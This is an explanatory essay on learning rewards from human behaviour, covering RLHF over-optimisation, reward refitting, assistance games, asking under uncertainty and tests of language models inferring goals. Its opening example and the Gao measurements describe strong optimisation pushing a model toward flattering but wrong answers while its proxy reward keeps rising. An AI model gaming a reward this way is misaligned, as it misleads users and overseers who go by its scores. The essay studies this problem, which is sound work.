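*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a program that normally gives two reasonable answers 49% of the time each and a rare bad one 2% of the time. To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose these are the true quality and the inferred reward of each answer:

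| Answer | Usual share | True quality | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flattering but wrong | 2% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

On the program's usual answers, the inferred reward is a decent guide, because it ranks the two common ones correctly. Now suppose that training multiplies each answer's share by exp(k × reward) and rescales the shares to add up to 100%. A larger k means stronger optimisation:

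| k | Share of flattering answers | Average inferred reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 21% | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 69% | 0.84 | 0.35 |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Strong optimisation selects the flattering answer and halves the true quality, while the inferred reward keeps rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

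The best measurements come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward to people's comparisons of a language model's answers and then train the model to maximise it. People judge answers instead of demonstrating them, but developers still infer the reward from people's choices. Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true reward, so researchers usually use a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the best-known experiment, which Gao and colleagues published in 2023. The gold reward rose and then declined as training moved the model further from its starting point (see the table).

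Fresh feedback reduces the problem. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) alternated between optimising a reward and refitting it to new judgements from a gold model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) plausibly explains that new judgements help because they cover answers that optimisation leads to but earlier comparisons barely covered. A gold model is more dependable than real people, who get tired and may prefer flattering answers.

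Rewards inferred from demonstrations need refitting too. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained a small language model on 4,000 example answers for adults and children. They inferred a reward from eight properties of an answer, including its length and its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, and kept refitting it as the model changed. Another language model then compared the results with the original model's answers:

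| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Imitating the examples | 79.0% |
| Imitation, then maximising the two ratings directly | 73.8% |
| Imitation, then maximising the inferred reward | 85.8% |

Maximising the ratings directly made the model worse than imitation alone. The inferred reward worked better, presumably because it reflected how the properties combine in the examples rather than treating a higher rating as always better. However, GPT-5.1 wrote the examples, so despite the paper's title, the experiment shows only that a reward can capture another model's style, not what people want.

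The same study found that a reward can score demonstrations above other answers without being much good for choosing among those others. The reward scored an example answer higher than one from a different model 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when Wiliński and colleagues used it to pick the best of 16 answers by that model, the chosen answer beat a random one only 58% of the time. They suggest the 16 answers may have been too alike for the choice to matter much.

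### Rerouting a driver and designing a city

Christiano contrasts driving with city design. Suppose an observer has fitted a reward to thousands of drivers' routes. An app could use that reward to suggest a detour, and a planning system could use it to lay out a new district.

Both decisions affect travel time. The detour changes it by a few minutes, well within the range that the drivers' choices covered. A new district also changes which trips people make, because it determines where they live, work and shop. The observer fitted the reward to trips with a known destination, so the observer can't tell from it whether a trip was worth making or whether people would have preferred a shop downstairs.

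Diverting one car hardly affects other drivers, but a new layout changes everyone's route at once, and a road that looks quick when few people use it may jam when everyone does. The planning system could correct for this with a traffic model, since the drivers' dislike of delay may not have changed.

A better traffic model wouldn't help with effects that the reward leaves out. One extra car barely bothers the people living along a detour. But a planning system that maximised the drivers' reward might knock down a street of houses to save each driver half a minute, because the reward includes no penalty for doing so. The drivers may care a great deal about those houses, but they never had to choose between a faster route and somebody's home.

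A bad district also takes longer to correct than a bad detour. The driver arrives late and ignores the app the next day, while residents may take years to notice the problem and decades to rebuild the district.

A deeper problem is that people may not yet have any criteria for judging a new situation. Shah makes this point about ambitious value learning. In 1880, for example, hardly anyone had a considered view on how much of a street to give up to parked cars. An observer with a perfect record of everyone's behaviour that year could not have inferred one, because people formed their views only after the cars arrived.

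The observer might instead try to predict what people would come to think of the car. Their opinion would depend on whether they first encountered it as a doctor's transport, a rich man's toy or a danger to their children, so someone would still have to decide which of these ways of forming an opinion should count.

### Keeping the task narrow

These problems are less serious for a system that doesn't try to design the whole city. It could check that every home is within walking distance of a bus stop, or draw ten versions of a square for the planner to choose from. This is narrow value learning in Christiano's sense, because the system learns the planner's subgoals and leaves the larger judgement to her. She can also recognise a good drawing she couldn't have produced, so a system that learns from her judgements isn't limited to her skill.

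Christiano thinks there may be a way to build a general solution out of IRL in simple domains. He thinks it might not be very complicated, but says it would need new ideas. The difficulty is that a plan can satisfy each subgoal and still be bad as a whole. The planner has to notice this herself, which becomes harder as the system does more of the work.

### Staying uncertain and asking

A system can also treat the reward as only partly learned. In *cooperative IRL*, or an assistance game, a person and a machine share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the person may then choose actions partly to inform the machine, and that the best machine takes this into account when interpreting them. A cook who wants help with an omelette might put the eggs next to the robot before she needs them, to show it what she is making.

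Uncertainty about what a person wants also gives the machine a reason to ask questions. Suppose a navigation app assigns a 70% probability to a driver wanting the fastest route and 30% to her wanting the coastal one. Choosing the wrong route would be as bad for her as a 10-minute delay, and answering a question would be as bad as a 1-minute delay. Going ahead without asking is as bad on average as a 3-minute delay, so the app should ask. Once the probability reaches 95%, the average falls to half a minute, and asking would be worse for her than going ahead.

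This protects the driver only if the possibilities include what she wants. If she needs to pass a pharmacy and that isn't one of them, the app may assign 95% probability to her wanting the fastest route and stop asking. A larger set of possible rewards makes this less likely. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work mostly used about ten possible values or fewer, in small grid worlds with unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* works with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) extends the theory to repeated interactions, in which both sides learn near-optimal policies.

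*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which reward a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. This matters little for the driver, who knows where she is going, but it is a serious objection for the city, because cooperative IRL assumes the person knows the true reward and the residents may not have formed one yet. A system could still help them by asking what they think of a temporary square before it builds a permanent one. But it would then be helping them form a preference, and the theory doesn't cover how to do that well.

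### Combining several kinds of evidence

Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections provide different evidence about a reward. A driver's trips show which routes she takes, but she can also compare two routes she would never have thought of. If she overrides the app, she shows where its current estimate of her reward is wrong. Wiliński and colleagues cite 2024 work on learning a single reward from both demonstrations and comparisons.

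Combining kinds of evidence is most useful when their errors differ. Someone who gives in to temptation while scrolling may compare two evenings sensibly the next morning. But someone who overestimates the damage gravel does to her tyres will avoid gravel, rank gravel routes low and override an app that suggests one. All three kinds of evidence will agree, and the observer will be more confident in the wrong answer. The observer also needs a choice model for each kind of evidence, so combining them makes the problem of mistakes easier to handle but doesn't remove it.

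### Language models that infer goals

Language models might provide the missing assumptions, because they are trained on a huge amount of writing about what people want and why they fail to get it. Most people would guess that a commuter who is late on wet mornings has misjudged the traffic, not that she is trying to be late, and a language model would probably produce the same explanation. Recent tests give some idea of how well such guesses work and where they come from.

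Some tests supply the assumptions themselves. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend flights over five rounds. In each round, a simulated user picks one of three flights, which differ in departure time, length, stops and price, and the model uses the picks to work out what the user cares about. The researchers measured how often each model's recommendation matched that of an ideal Bayesian assistant:

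| Model | Agreement with the ideal assistant |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 33% |
| Without special training | close to 33% |
| Trained on what users really chose | 69% |
| Trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations | 84% |

Training on the ideal assistant's guesses worked better than training on the right answers, probably because the guesses reflect what one can reasonably conclude from a few choices. The comparison does favour the model trained on the assistant's own recommendations. More importantly, the users had fixed weights on the four features and always chose the best flight, except in the tests with added noise. The models therefore learned to infer preferences in a setting designed to make the hard assumptions true.

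*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could infer what people wanted from a digital assistant, such as finding out whether an item was recyclable. It used 3,477 recordings from 348 people wearing camera glasses. When choosing among four similar goals, people were right 93% of the time and the best model 84%. When the models had to state the goal themselves, the best, GPT-4.1, scored 55%, with half marks for borderline answers. Newer models may well do better. But the wearers were following scripts, and about two thirds of the goals were searches, so the results are only weak evidence of how well models can infer larger aims.

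*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines a language model with an explicit model of how people plan. On 300 scenarios in which someone looks for things in a flat, the combination was more accurate overall than other text-only methods. In these scenarios, too, the person has a definite goal and there is a right answer.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, examined what language models assume about people. They showed several models from 2024 pairs of choices between bundles of sweets and asked which choice was stronger evidence that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's resulting ranking of 47 choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking and at 0.95 with that of a standard method that assumes softmax choice and applies Bayes' rule, so the model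 in effect did much the same as Bayesian IRL.

That is not reassuring, because people don't choose as the model assumed. When GPT-4o predicted people's choices between thousands of gambles, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the gamble of higher expected value, but people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. When Liu and colleagues told it that the choosers were monkeys, its predictions came closer to what people did. People also assume that others are more rational than they really are, so GPT-4o may have learned the assumption from their writing. Readers may find its inferences convincing because they make the same mistake.

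Researchers can also ask a language model about people's preferences without showing it any behaviour. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and about 2,900 Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choices correlated with a random person's at 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.22 between two people. This is partly because the model was more consistent than people, who changed their minds about a quarter of the time when they saw the same pair again a month later. After adjusting for this inconsistency, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model picks the majority's preference 86% to 92% of the time, though with a wide margin of error.

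This is good evidence that text contains information about what people typically want, including how they trade income against a longer life. It doesn't show that a model can infer what a particular person wants. Telling GPT-5.4 the respondent's age, family situation and attitudes to work, money and risk made no meaningful difference. Abdel Haq and colleagues also can't rule out that the model reproduces people's biases as if they were preferences. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) tested whether a model could learn an individual decision-maker's attitude to risk from past choices and apply it to new ones. The model did this reliably for some kinds of preference but kept failing for others.

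Language models therefore take assumptions from text. This is still useful, because behaviour alone can't supply these assumptions and most of what people believe about one another's everyday aims is roughly right. The assumptions help least where people's beliefs about each other are wrong, or where nobody has written about the situation because nobody has faced it.

### Familiar cases and quick corrections

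An inferred reward is safest to use on cases close to the ones it was inferred from, in a domain where errors show quickly. A navigation app mostly recommends roads that other people have driven, and if it sends drivers down a bad one, their detours reveal the error within days. The company can then refit the reward before the error does much harm. Quick correction also limits over-optimisation, because drivers soon provide data on the roads that the reward overrates.

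Having many familiar cases doesn't make an inferred reward reliable if its errors stay hidden. A pension adviser can learn from millions of earlier savers who made choices much like her client's. But if she infers that he is comfortable with risk when he has never thought about it, neither of them may discover the mistake until the market falls when he is 66.
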